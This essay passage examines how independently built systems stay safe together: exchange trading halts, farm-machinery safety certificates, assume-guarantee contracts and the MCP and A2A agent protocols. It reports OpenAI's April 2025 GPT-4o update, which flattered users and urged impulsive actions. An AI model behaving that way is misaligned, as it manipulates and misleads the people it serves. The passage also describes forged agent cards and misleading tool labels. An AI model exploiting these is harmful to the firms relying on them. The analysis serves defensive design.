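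The exchanges also revised the halts that apply to the whole stock market. The old halts required a fall of at least 10 per cent in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, and the flash crash did not trigger them. The new ones depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. Falls of 7 per cent and 13 per cent each stop trading for 15 minutes if they occur before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

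On 24 August 2015, shares fell sharply at the opening after losses in China. The price bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in fewer than 500 shares and funds, most of them exchange-traded funds. These funds hold a basket of shares and normally trade close to its value, because traders buy one and sell the other when the prices differ. When some of the shares or the fund itself had paused, traders could not do this safely, and some funds traded far below the value of what they held. The bands had prevented one-cent trades but had also interfered with the trading that keeps prices consistent. The exchanges later changed how they reopen a security after a pause.

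Market-wide halts first occurred under the new rules in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell 7 per cent on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time, but the index did not reach the 13 per cent limit on any of those days. Trading resumed without a repeat of the wild prices of 2010, and an industry working group later judged that the halts had worked as intended. But investors had real reasons to sell that month, so March 2020 was a better test of whether halts keep trading orderly during bad news than of whether they can stop a collapse caused by programs reacting to one another. Halts can also make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before one begins.

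Cliff and Northrop had warned that such controls change the market's behaviour in ways nobody can fully predict, and the pauses of August 2015 support their warning. They also pointed out that rules differed between the world's trading centres, leaving gaps between them.

These controls apply to the exchanges and leave the trading programs unchanged. Similarly, the operator of a marketplace for AI agents could stop all deals when prices or volumes move too fast, and experiments with language-model traders could show which limits work. The operator would not need to know which model each agent uses, but all deals would have to pass through its system, and it would need a measure that shows trouble as clearly as a share price does. Both may be missing when agents negotiate by sending each other messages.

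### Records across brokers and exchanges

Kirilenko and colleagues could identify every buyer and seller because all E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, which gives its records to the CFTC. Shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, and no single record tracked an order from one to another. This was one reason the joint investigation took so long.

The SEC responded with the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that records each order in US shares and share options from when a broker receives it until someone changes, cancels or completes it. The commission required it in 2012 and approved a plan in 2016, but brokers began reporting only in 2020. The database does not cover futures, so anyone investigating a similar crash would still have to combine it with the CFTC's records.

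The database has since run into disputes over privacy and cost. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on how exchanges and brokers should split the database's cost. By then the audit trail had been collecting data for five years, but its funding was unsettled.

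An audit trail does not stop a crash, and even a complete one might not settle what caused it. Aldrich and colleagues had data on every order at the best ten E-mini prices but could not say why programs had withdrawn their orders. To find out, an investigator would need the programs themselves or their owners' testimony. An audit trail would be harder to keep for AI agents than for shares, where every order has a price, a quantity and a broker who must report it.

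## Farm machinery: safety certificates that combine across manufacturers

Exchanges limit trading programs without examining them, but makers of farm machinery need to know more about one another's products, because one company's machine may drive another's while people stand nearby. For example, a round baler coupled to a tractor can control the tractor's speed and steering to follow the swath (the row of cut hay or straw on the ground), then stop the tractor to eject each finished bale. A fault in the baler could therefore set another company's tractor moving at the wrong moment.

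Nobody can test every combination of tractor, implement and sensor in advance. Fifty tractor models and forty implements make 2,000 pairs, and a choice of ten add-on sensors raises that to 20,000 combinations. Before the industry had a common scheme, manufacturers analysed particular pairs together, and the function worked only for those pairs.

The farmer usually owns both machines and can switch them off, so the combination does not fully meet Maier's test for a system of systems. But the manufacturers design and update the machines separately, and few farmers could judge whether a combination is safe. Someone who uses an AI agent bought from one company with a service bought from another is in a similar position.

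### A shared interface and a common test

Tractors and implements communicate through ISOBUS, the industry's name for the ISO 11783 standard. ISO's *Tractors and machinery for agriculture and forestry* (2022), one part of that standard, defines the messages they exchange. The Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF), an association of manufacturers, writes guidelines that supplement the standard. In 2019 it launched Tractor Implement Management (TIM), which lets an implement control a tractor. According to Future Farming's *Growing number of brands get AEF TIM certification* (2020), SDF obtained the first certificate for a tractor and Krone the first for an implement, and Kubota was the first to certify both.

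AEF's *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)* describes the procedure for certifying machines for TIM. A laboratory tests a development version of the machine against ISO 11783 and the AEF guidelines. Once it passes, AEF supplies a digital certificate for the manufacturer to build into the machine. A second certification, which the manufacturer may carry out itself, covers the machine with this certificate and its final software. When a farmer first connects a tractor and an implement, each machine checks the other's certificate, and they exchange a shared key. They check the key again whenever the farmer starts the combination, and TIM works only if the check succeeds.

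The digital certificate shows that a machine passed the common test, but it gives little assurance about a particular pair of machines working together in the field. AEF requires products to meet safety standards, but its declaration for manufacturers makes them alone responsible for the safety of their products. AEF limits its role to providing a framework in which manufacturers can ensure compatibility.

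Manufacturers also test their products against one another's at events called Plugfests, which began in 2001. Engineers run up to 48 tests in 45-minute slots, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *AEF SPRING PLUGFEST BRINGS AG INDUSTRY TOGETHER FOR INTEROPERABILITY TESTING*. In June 2025 about 100 people took tractors, balers, spreaders and other machines to Warendorf, Germany, to test TIM across brands in working conditions. AEF's *Machine Plugfest 2025* reports enthusiastic feedback but gives no count of the combinations that failed. By then AEF had released a guideline for second-generation TIM, and it scheduled another European Plugfest for September 2026.

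### Certificates that depend on conditions

An ordinary safety certificate applies to a fixed product under fixed conditions. Schneider and Trapp (2011) developed an alternative for machines whose partners are unknown when engineers certify them. A conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, contains several possible guarantees. Each guarantee depends on demands, which are safety properties that other machines must guarantee, and on runtime evidence that the machines collect during use, such as a sensor reading or a tractor's position.

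Safety experts, independent organisations or authorised bodies check by hand that each guarantee holds whenever its conditions are met, then issue the certificate. The manufacturer stores the conditions in the machine as simple logical formulas. When machines connect, their software works out which guarantees apply. *WAP* (2021), an article on machine-readable safety information, describes the result as a valid certificate for the whole system of systems.

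Someone still has to decide what the combined system must do to be safe. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that combining safe systems does not automatically produce a safe whole, because a part's manufacturer does not know every way others will use it. They propose that one system organise each cooperation and take responsibility for its safety while it lasts. Their farm example assumes that the manufacturers have agreed to give this responsibility to the maker of the application, in this case the baler's manufacturer.

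The combination thus has an integrator for as long as the machines work together. The baler's manufacturer cannot order the tractor's manufacturer to improve its product, just as Boeing could not order improvements to the Army's radios. But it can state in advance what it needs from a tractor and limit what the baler does when the tractor falls short.

### An untested tractor and a reduced mode

The baler's engineers begin with the hazards of the whole baling operation. For each function, they ask what would result if it did not happen, or happened when it shouldn't. EMC2's *WP6*, a document from a European research project, applies these questions to the hydraulic valves. If oil flows without a proper request, the baler's rear gate may open when it must stay shut. The fault may lie in a sensor, the software of either machine or a third company's device.

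The engineers deal with causes inside the baler by ordinary safety engineering. They turn causes outside it into demands and runtime evidence. One such hazard is that the tractor starts moving by itself while someone stands beside it. The farm machinery safety standard ISO 25119 grades protection against such faults from level a to level e, the strictest. In an example by the method's developers, the hazard calls for level d near homes, but level c is enough where bystanders are rare. A simplified certificate for the baler could then have three guarantees:

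| Guarantee | Demand on the tractor | Runtime evidence | What the baler may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Protection against unintended starts at level d | None | Steer, control speed and start the tractor anywhere |
| Limited by place | Protection at level c | The tractor is away from homes | The same, but only there |
| Default | None | None | Neither steer nor start the tractor |

Let D mean that the tractor guarantees level d, C that it guarantees at least level c, and L that it is away from homes. The full guarantee holds if D is true, and the guarantee limited by place holds if both C and L are true (C ∧ L). The default always holds.

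Suppose a farmer couples the baler to a tractor guaranteed at level c and starts work in a remote field. The check begins with the tractor and the positioning device, which depend on no other machines, and passes their results to the baler. The full guarantee fails because D is false, but the baler may still steer and start the tractor because C and L are true.

The farmer then moves the same tractor to a field beside a playground. L is now false, so only the default guarantee applies. The driver has to steer and to start the tractor after each bale, but the baler can still do the rest of its work. A certificate without conditions would have to cover the worst case everywhere, so it would rule out automatic driving even on the remote field. Schneider and colleagues see the performance gained by using conditions as a main benefit of the method. Guarantees can also determine settings such as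 the maximum speed.

The reduced mode is safe only if the check is reliable. An outdated map could leave L true beside a new housing estate. The engineers also have to decide how the baler returns control to the driver if L becomes false while the tractor is moving, since the driver may not be ready to steer.

Like this method, AEF's procedure for TIM checks certificates when machines connect. AEF describes checking that both machines hold valid certificates, but does not describe comparing their safety guarantees to choose a mode. Conditional certificates would therefore add to the published scheme, although their developers report using them in industrial projects.

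### How two contracts combine

Computer scientists model such arrangements as assume-guarantee contracts. A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about a component's surroundings and G is a guarantee about the component's behavior. A component satisfies the contract if G holds whenever A does. If A doesn't hold, the component can do anything without breaking the contract.

To combine contracts, engineers first write each guarantee so that it includes its own condition. G becomes "if A, then G", which is the same as ¬A ∨ G, where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". For two contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) in this form, the combined contract (A, G) is:

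G = G₁ ∧ G₂

A = (A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬(G₁ ∧ G₂)

The combination provides both guarantees. Its surroundings must meet both components' assumptions, except those that one component meets for the other. The last part of the formula for A removes those assumptions, because it covers only cases that cannot arise while both components satisfy their contracts.

Suppose the baler's contract assumes that the tractor will not start on its own and that the position signal is correct. The tractor's contract guarantees that it will not start on its own if its brakes are maintained. The combination then needs only maintained brakes and a correct position signal. The baler's manufacturer does not have to ask the farmer to rule out the tractor starting on its own despite maintained brakes, because that would breach the tractor's contract.

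Circular assumptions need more care. The baler might guarantee valid commands only if the tractor reports its speed accurately, while the tractor guarantees accurate reports only if it receives valid commands. If the commands are invalid and the reports are inaccurate, neither machine breaks its contract, because each one's assumption is false. The two contracts alone therefore don't ensure that the commands will be valid or the reports accurate.

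Adding an order in time can make the reasoning sound. Suppose each machine guarantees correct behaviour at every step if the other behaved correctly at all earlier steps. At the first step there are no earlier steps, so both must behave correctly. Both must then behave correctly at the second step, and so on for every later step.

This proof works for guarantees whose violation happens at a definite moment, such as "never send an invalid command". It fails for promises that something will eventually happen. If a buyer's agent will pay once the goods have left and a seller's agent will send the goods once the money has arrived, both can wait forever without breaking a contract. The firms have to remove this circular dependency, for example by having a third party hold the money. Conditional certificates avoid the problem because they are checked in one direction, from the supporting machines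 up to the application, so no guarantee depends on itself.

### Safety arguments in separate modules

A contract states a guarantee but gives no reason to believe it. The reasons belong in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, supported by evidence such as test results and hazard analyses. In a modular safety case, each part of the system has its own argument, which lists what it relies on from the others. If the manufacturer changes the tractor's brakes, it has to revise the tractor's argument, but the baler's can stay the same as long as the tractor still provides what the baler's argument relies on. European air traffic providers similarly agree on shared assumptions when they plan a change, although they do so by negotiation.

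Engineers have also proposed making these modules machine-readable. A digital dependability identity contains a component's safety requirements, the arguments that it meets them and the supporting evidence. The manufacturer issues it with the component and keeps it up to date. *WAP* treats conditional certificates as an early step towards such identities. These certificates contain the conditions and guarantees but leave the full argument with the experts who approved them.

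### Two agents from different firms

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent buys parts from a supplier's sales agent. The manufacturer could guarantee that its agent places only properly formatted orders within a spending limit, provided the supplier's offers are signed and in an agreed format. The supplier could guarantee that its agent confirms only parts in stock, provided the orders are valid. The two firms can check some guarantees much better than others.

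| Desired guarantee | How the firms can check it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses only permitted tools and records | Test the access controls | The agent misuses a permitted tool |
| No order exceeds €10,000, and a day's orders stay below €50,000 | The payment service refuses anything larger | The agent makes many bad purchases within the limits |
| Orders follow the agreed format | The receiving software rejects other messages | A correctly formatted order is for the wrong part |
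| The agent interprets messages correctly | Sample conversations give an error rate | New wording leads to a mistake |
| The two agents together do no harm | Joint tests cover only the situations that the firms try | The agents get into a situation that nobody tried |

The guarantees on permissions, spending and format are the easiest to check because ordinary software outside the language model enforces them. A payment service that refuses orders above €10,000 does so whichever model wrote the order. A guarantee based on tests of the model's behaviour, however, may no longer hold after the owner changes the model. Schneider and colleagues point out that safety designs for machines with learned components also usually give the responsibility to simpler supervising software, because learned components have no complete specification.

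The firms can settle some questions of interpretation by requiring a fixed format. If an order for "40 units" could mean 40 bolts or 40 boxes of bolts, they can add a field for the unit and reject orders without it. But every such field narrows what the agents can discuss, and companies use language models partly because the models can handle requests that don't fit predefined fields.

Harm from joint behaviour is harder to cover in a contract. Suppose the sales agent raises its price when orders arrive quickly, and the purchasing agent orders early when prices rise. Each reaction makes sense alone, but together they push the price up and fill the manufacturer's warehouse with bolts it doesn't need, without either agent breaking its contract. The daily limit caps the manufacturer's loss at €50,000 a day but does not stop the purchases.

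If the firms foresee this loop, they can write a rule against it, such as a fixed price for each week. Applying the composition rule will not reveal the loop, because it yields only consequences of the guarantees they wrote down. A successful check at connection therefore provides no evidence about hazards that nobody listed. The same is true of the baler, but its engineers have a limited set of functions to work through, and a faulty valve can do only a few things.

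The firms would also have to look for shared causes of failure. Software can help by tracing the services a machine uses at runtime and reporting any that depend on the same source. If the manufacturer uses a second agent to review the first agent's purchases, and both run on the same model, the second may miss the first's errors. The firms could require each agent's certificate to name its model, but they would have to trust the owner's statement.

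*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, a survey by Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), suggests that work on agents is still far from such certificates. In all four fields it covers (power systems, autonomous vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks), it found too few safety guarantees that hold when conditions change or someone attacks the system. It also found little connection between formal verification, which proves properties of a design, and monitoring during operation. Conditional certificates need this connection because experts approve the argument beforehand and the machines check its conditions later.

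Al-Refai and colleagues also separate the reliability of each agent from trust between agents, because a small error can spread as agents pass it on. They recommend a common assurance framework for different fields, modelled on the graded certification used by aviation and car makers. A supplier could learn from such grades how thoroughly the purchasing agent had been tested, but not what hazards this particular pair of agents would create.

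In the baler example, the application's manufacturer analyses the hazards of the whole operation. Two firms trading under a contract could assign this task to either firm or to the operator of their marketplace. The developers of conditional certificates consider them mostly suited to closed ecosystems, in which everyone follows common rules and engineers know in advance how the systems may interact. Agents that meet on the open internet have neither common rules nor a known set of interactions, and nobody is responsible for working out what could go wrong between them.

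## MCP and A2A: the protocols between agents, tools and other agents

AI agents now have two shared message standards, like the one that lets tractors and implements from rival makers exchange commands. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another on a remote server. Google released A2A on 9 April 2025 (Bhagwat, 2026, *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?*). Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects.

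A single purchase can involve both protocols. A manufacturer's purchasing agent might use MCP to check the stock of bolts in the company's own warehouse system, then use A2A to order more from a supplier's sales agent.

### Checking the stock through MCP

Three programs take part in an MCP exchange. The host is the application that runs the language model, the client is a connector inside the host, and the server is a service that offers tools, in this case the warehouse system. The current version of MCP is dated 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists what is new in it. A stock check now takes up to five steps:

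1. The client may ask which protocol versions and features the server supports. Every server must be able to answer.
2. The client requests the list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description for the model to read, and a schema that specifies which arguments the tool accepts.
3. The model reads the descriptions and chooses a tool, such as one that looks up stock.
4. The client sends a call with the tool's name and its arguments, for example the part number of the bolt. The call also carries the protocol version and the client's features.
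5. The server returns a result marked "complete", or one marked "input required" that contains questions. If there are questions, the client repeats the call with the answers attached.

The questions let a tool check with a person before it acts. The database company Supabase wants to use them to confirm a new project's cost or a query that would delete data, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post.

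In earlier versions of MCP, an initial exchange opened a session. Each request now stands alone, so any copy of the server can answer it. If a server needs to keep information between calls, it issues a reference, which the model passes back as an argument. The tool's name also appears in the header of the web request, so a company's gateway can block a particular tool without reading the message. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* warned before the release that the overhaul would shift critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

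MCP manages access rights through OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a person or company grant a program limited access to an account. An authorisation server issues the credentials. Under the July version, a client must not use credentials from one authorisation server with another. If a response names its issuer, the client must check that name before proceeding. This fixes a flaw that could have led a client to confuse two authorisation servers.

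### Handing over the order through A2A

The supplier publishes an agent card, a file at a standard web address that lists the agent's identity, skills, service addresses and accepted sign-in methods. The purchasing agent reads the card before it has any reason to trust the supplier. AG2's *Card Signing* (documentation for a toolkit for building agents) explains that anyone who can alter or replace the card can send the orders to a different host, remove a sign-in requirement or advertise skills that the real agent lacks. The supplier can therefore attach a digital signature, which ties the card's contents to a cryptographic key, but both signing the card and checking the signature are optional.

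The purchasing agent then signs in by one of the methods listed on the card. Version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires servers to reject requests with missing or invalid credentials. Once signed in, the purchasing agent may be able to fetch an extended card that lists more skills, and the supplier can show different details to customers with different levels of access.

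Next the purchasing agent sends a message asking for 4,000 bolts. The message can contain text, files, links or structured data. The sales agent either replies directly or creates a task, the unit of work in A2A, and gives it an identifier. Bhagwat counts eight states that a task can be in.

| State | In the bolt order | Is the task over? |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The supplier's server has accepted the request | No |
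| Working | The sales agent is checking stock and prices | No |
| Input required | The sales agent needs an answer, such as which coating to supply | No |
| Authorisation required | The sales agent needs another credential, such as access to the buyer's account with a carrier | No |
| Completed | The sales agent has finished and returned its result | Yes |
| Failed | An error stopped the work | Yes |
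| Cancelled | The buyer asked to stop and the supplier's server did so | Yes |
| Rejected | The sales agent declined the work | Yes |

The purchasing agent can check the task's state at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or give a web address for notifications. The result, which A2A calls an artifact, might be a quotation or an order confirmation. The agent can also ask to cancel the task, but the specification does not guarantee success, since the task may already have finished.

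Neither protocol ensures that an order goes through only once. If an MCP connection breaks before the result arrives, the client has to resend the request with a new ID, even though the tool may have already carried it out. In A2A, every message has an ID that the receiver can use to recognise duplicates, but doesn't have to. Looking up the stock twice does no harm, but a factory that orders 4,000 bolts could receive 8,000 unless the supplier's software checks for repeats.

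Throughout the exchange, the buyer sees only the sales agent's card, the task and its states. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that A2A's designers assumed the buyer would never see the sales agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

### What the protocols settle

Between them, the protocols answer most of the questions that two programs have to settle before they can exchange anything.

| | MCP | A2A |
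|---|---|---|
| Format | Calls to named tools, with a schema for the arguments | Messages made of text, files, links or structured data |
| Discovery | A list of tools from each server | A card at a standard web address |
| Status | Complete or input required, with an optional extension for long tasks | Eight task states |
| Access | OAuth 2.1 | Sign-in methods listed on the card, with optional signatures |
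| Version | A date on every request | A number on every request |

They settle much less about whether the exchange will turn out well for either firm.

### Words that mean different things to different firms

An MCP schema can require a quantity to be a number, but it can't ensure that "available" in the warehouse system means bolts that nobody has reserved rather than all the bolts on the shelf. Two firms are even more likely to use a word differently. If the sales agent gives 20 November as the delivery date, the supplier may mean the day the lorry leaves while the manufacturer takes it to mean the day it arrives. The factory could then run out of bolts even though every message was valid.

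Task states can mislead in the same way. A supplier might mark a task completed once its agent has entered the order, while the manufacturer's software treats the bolts as delivered. In A2A, "completed" marks the end of the task, and the firms have to agree on what that means for the goods.

Within one company, developers avoid many misunderstandings by passing the full context between agents. Reid and colleagues found that when one agent sent a customer's query to a specialist agent, the specialist typically received the whole original context. A2A lets firms cooperate without sharing such context, but the sales agent then cannot see the production schedule that would explain what the manufacturer means by "urgent".

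An agent that notices an ambiguity can ask about it by returning "input required", but a language model may not notice and may act on the most likely reading. Firms can also agree on an extension, an addition to the protocol with its own web identifier, which could define "delivery date" the same way for everyone who uses it. If the supplier marks the extension as required on its card, its server returns an error to clients that do not support it. That would protect buyers from this misunderstanding but exclude any that had not adopted the extension.

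### What else the protocols leave open

A genuine card can still contain false claims. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference guide to A2A's data types, describes a skill as "largely a descriptive concept", covering behaviour at which the agent is likely to succeed. As with signed route records, a signature proves only who made the claim, not that the sales agent can handle an order for 4,000 bolts.

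MCP has the same difficulty with tool annotations, which are a server's labels for its tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". In a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the project's contributors explain that an application might run a trusted server's read-only tools automatically but ask the user to confirm a destructive one. A false label could therefore remove the confirmation, and the specification tells developers to distrust annotations unless they trust the server. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) lists five proposals for new annotations. Several would help an application detect when one session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. More precise labels would help with honest servers, but an attacker can misuse them as easily as the old ones.

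Delegated authority is another gap. The supplier can identify a caller through sign-in and limit what that caller does on the supplier's system, but it also needs to know what the manufacturer has authorised its agent to buy. A2A's request to send a message has no standard field for a spending limit. The manufacturer could put one in the free-form metadata, but the supplier's software would have to be set up to look for it. The problem grows if the sales agent passes part of the job to a carrier's agent, because the manufacturer may never learn that the carrier is involved. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent acting for another generally have only some of the first agent's permissions. Under both protocols, the owners have to arrange this themselves.

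The protocols also do not control how an agent behaves. The tools page of the current Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but leaves developers free to design the interaction as they like. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), from November of that year, required applications to obtain the user's consent before running any tool or sharing any data, but acknowledged that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". That is fair, because a message format cannot detect whether someone read a warning before clicking on it.

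The protocols also don't determine who pays if the wrong bolts arrive. A supplier and a manufacturer can settle this in their contract, if they have one. Two firms whose agents met through a public card may have no agreement beyond the order itself, and would then have to rely on general law.

Finally, no participant can see the whole system. An A2A client can list only the tasks it has permission to see, and a server must not reveal that other tasks exist. This protects the supplier's other customers, but it also prevents a buyer from noticing that fifty other purchasing agents are ordering the same bolts. MCP now has conventions for attaching a tracing number to requests, which would let investigators match the records of different firms. But each firm still keeps its own records and the conventions don't oblige it to share them, so investigators would have much less to work with than the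 audit trail for US shares provides.

### Who runs the protocols and who tests the software

MCP joined the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. A2A was a separate Linux Foundation project until it joined in August 2026, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), although some earlier articles said it had already joined. The foundation has a governing board and a technical committee, and its members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which compete with one another in AI. Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* lists ten projects, including Goose, an open-source agent, and AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents.

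Anyone can suggest a change to MCP, but a small group decides. Contributors develop a proposal, often in a working group, and then need a working group or the Core Maintainers to sponsor it for formal review. The Core Maintainers help choose which proposals go into each release. Interest groups can only make recommendations, according to the tool annotations group's charter on the Model Context Protocol site.

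In November 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers announced a schedule of two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. They will stop accepting new features two and a half months before a release. In the last month they will accept only critical security fixes and fixes for serious defects, and these need a full vote of the Core Maintainers. A company that builds on MCP will know when to expect changes, but it has no vote on them unless one of its employees is a Core Maintainer.

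A dispute over MCP's security shows how much depends on the people who control a shared layer. According to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026), researchers at the security company Ox found that the way MCP handles system commands could let attackers take over servers. They raised the problem repeatedly from November 2025 and argued that one change to the protocol could have reduced the risk in many software packages. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to make the change. This answer is defensible, since a program that starts tools on a user's own computer has to run commands, but it left the developers of those packages to each protect their own software.

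Testing is mostly up to the developers as well. Most of them build on software development kits (SDKs), libraries that handle the messages. The MCP maintainers release test versions of the main SDKs six weeks before a new specification and invite developers to try them with their own software. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, A2A has SDKs in six languages and an integration testing kit. Neither arrangement resembles the laboratory tests and certificates for farm machinery. Even a complete conformance test would only show that a program sends correct messages, and A2A has no equivalent of the hazard analysis by the baler's engineers.

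### Downloads, backers and working connections

The MCP project reports nearly half a billion downloads of its main SDKs each month. The figure shows wide interest, but it does not count users, since automated systems may download the same library every time they rebuild a program. The monitoring company Honeycomb has better evidence of actual use. Its director of AI strategy says agents now make nearly 20 per cent of the interactive queries on its service each month, though this is one company's figure and comes from an endorsement of the July release.

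The A2A project's announcement cites more than 150 supporting organisations, built-in support from Google, Amazon and Microsoft's cloud services, and production use in supply chains and finance. *A2A agent card*, by the website-analysis company Lumar, reports that the big agent platforms support the protocol, but its evidence for this comes from the A2A project and the Linux Foundation. It lists SAP, Salesforce and ServiceNow as having only announced support, while the project says that they already use A2A to connect workflows. It also reports no verifiably identified publisher of an agent card on the open web. Companies may be exchanging tasks through private cards, which a search of the open web would miss. But public cards are the part of A2A meant for strangers, and there is little evidence that firms publish them, although Lumar notes that agents already request the address where a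 card would be published.

The consultations by Reid and colleagues support this caution. The researchers found that companies rarely connected agents by design, and they had not yet seen a company link agents from different business functions through an explicit protocol. If companies had not done this internally, they were unlikely to be doing it with one another. However, the sample was small. The researchers thank ten people for advice on industry practice and present their findings as a snapshot of a new and fast-moving field. The findings therefore cannot rule out the production use that A2A's supporters describe elsewhere.

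The two protocols are therefore at different stages of adoption. Developers have connected many agents to tools through MCP, while most evidence for A2A shows that platforms support it and firms have endorsed it. Documented cases of two firms whose agents trade through A2A every day are harder to find.

### Thin by design

Both protocols do little, and people who study them can draw opposite conclusions from this. One is that rivals can cooperate because the protocols do so little. Before A2A, developers had to write new code for every pair of agents built on different frameworks, a problem similar to the thousands of tractor and implement combinations. A supplier probably wouldn't join a scheme that made it reveal its pricing rules or its model. Internet operators accepted BGP partly because it let them keep their policies secret, and they later added checks on the origin of routes.

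A thin protocol layer also spreads connections faster than safeguards. Many corporate technology teams have told the Agentic AI Foundation that developers connected a dozen MCP servers to their coding agents before anyone responsible for the company's systems could ask about them. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) listed almost forty threats to MCP systems in twelve categories, and noted that data leaks had already happened. Both organisations have some interest in the subject, since the foundation was promoting its new release and the coalition exists to work on AI security. Still, the foundation had little reason to exaggerate how carelessly people had adopted its own protocol.

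So far, the evidence on MCP fits the second conclusion better, although the first also holds, because nobody would have connected so many servers through a protocol with stricter requirements. The maintainers began to catch up in the July version, which lets companies control tools at a gateway and tightens the rules on credentials. But when it came out, most enterprises were still running the version from the previous November. It is too early to tell for A2A, because few known connections cross company boundaries.

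Card signatures will be an early test. Like route records, they are useful only if someone checks them, but a supplier and a buyer can start using them without waiting for other firms. This is easier than protecting a route across a dozen networks. The buyer also needs a reliable way to learn which key belongs to the supplier. A firm that already trades with the supplier can ask for the key, but a stranger's agent would need a registry or another third party to confirm it.

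## Model updates and the loss of the tested configuration

Every A2A request carries a version number, but the number identifies only the message format, so the model that writes the message can change without the number changing. If either the format or the model changes, the system no longer matches the configuration that was validated. A format mismatch usually causes an error at once, whereas a change in a model's behaviour can go unnoticed for days or weeks.

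### A2A's new message format

The A2A project froze version 1.0 of its specification on 12 March 2026, a little over seven months after version 0.3. An agent card gave one web address in version 0.3, but now lists several, each with its own protocol version. Version 1.0 also renamed operations and task states; for example, "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING". In August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation warned developers that almost everything in the 2025 guides was now wrong about individual fields.

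*The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on a Google developer forum, describes what happens when two firms upgrade at different times. It covers six pairings, with old and new clients each tried against an old server, a new server, and a new server running a compatibility mode for old clients. Five pairings worked. The old client failed against the new server without the compatibility mode because it looked for the agent's address in a field that no longer existed. It stopped before sending any message, with an error that named the missing field. The test agent only returned a greeting, so the test shows little about complicated tasks, but it shows where a mismatch appears. The compatibility mode is off by default, so a supplier that upgrades without changing its settings locks out customers who have not upgraded.

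Developers could not all upgrade together, because the software kits for different programming languages were released months apart. The Python kit reached an early test version on 10 April, according to *github a2aproject/a2a-python v1.0.0-alpha.1* (2026). The JavaScript kit reached general release on 22 July, more than four months after the specification froze. The Agentic AI Foundation advises developers to plan for gaps of that length. The first general release for Java took six months and seven test versions, according to Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released*. The Java kit's developers fixed several faults after testing it against the kits for other languages.

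Some incompatibilities appear only in use. Version 0.3 servers accepted a quick reply followed by task updates in the same stream, but the 1.0 software treats this as an error. An agent that still replies this way will start normally and fail the first time it does so, though its owner will get an error message that points to the cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The model kept its name, and people used it as before. OpenAI did not announce the update prominently because it expected the change to be subtle.

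OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, describes the response. Staff monitored the new version for two days and by Sunday knew something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

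OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks before release.

| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of questions | Results generally looked good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful in use | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
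| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | These users seemed to like the model |

The measurements were good, but a few testers were uneasy about the model. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

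The cause appears to have been a combination of changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI was a full integrator. It specified and built the model, tested the finished combination and could withdraw it within a day. Its published description of how its models should behave already discouraged flattery, but its tests did not cover it. Two firms that each see only their own agent are in a much weaker position. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent became this agreeable, it might accept worse prices from the sales agent, yet every A2A message would still be valid. However, the OpenAI case concerned people using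 ChatGPT, and the company's account does not mention any effect on other firms' agents.

### How long a tested configuration lasts

A simple model can estimate how quickly a configuration goes out of date. Suppose n components change independently and at random, each at an average rate of λ changes per day. The chance that one component is unchanged after t days is e^(−λt). The chance that all n are unchanged is the product, e^(−nλt), so the configuration lasts 1/(nλ) days on average.

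Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a harness (the software that runs its loop and carries out its actions) and a scaffold (its tools, memory and other services). Two trading agents therefore have six components, and the two firms' A2A kits, the warehouse system and a payment service bring the total to ten.

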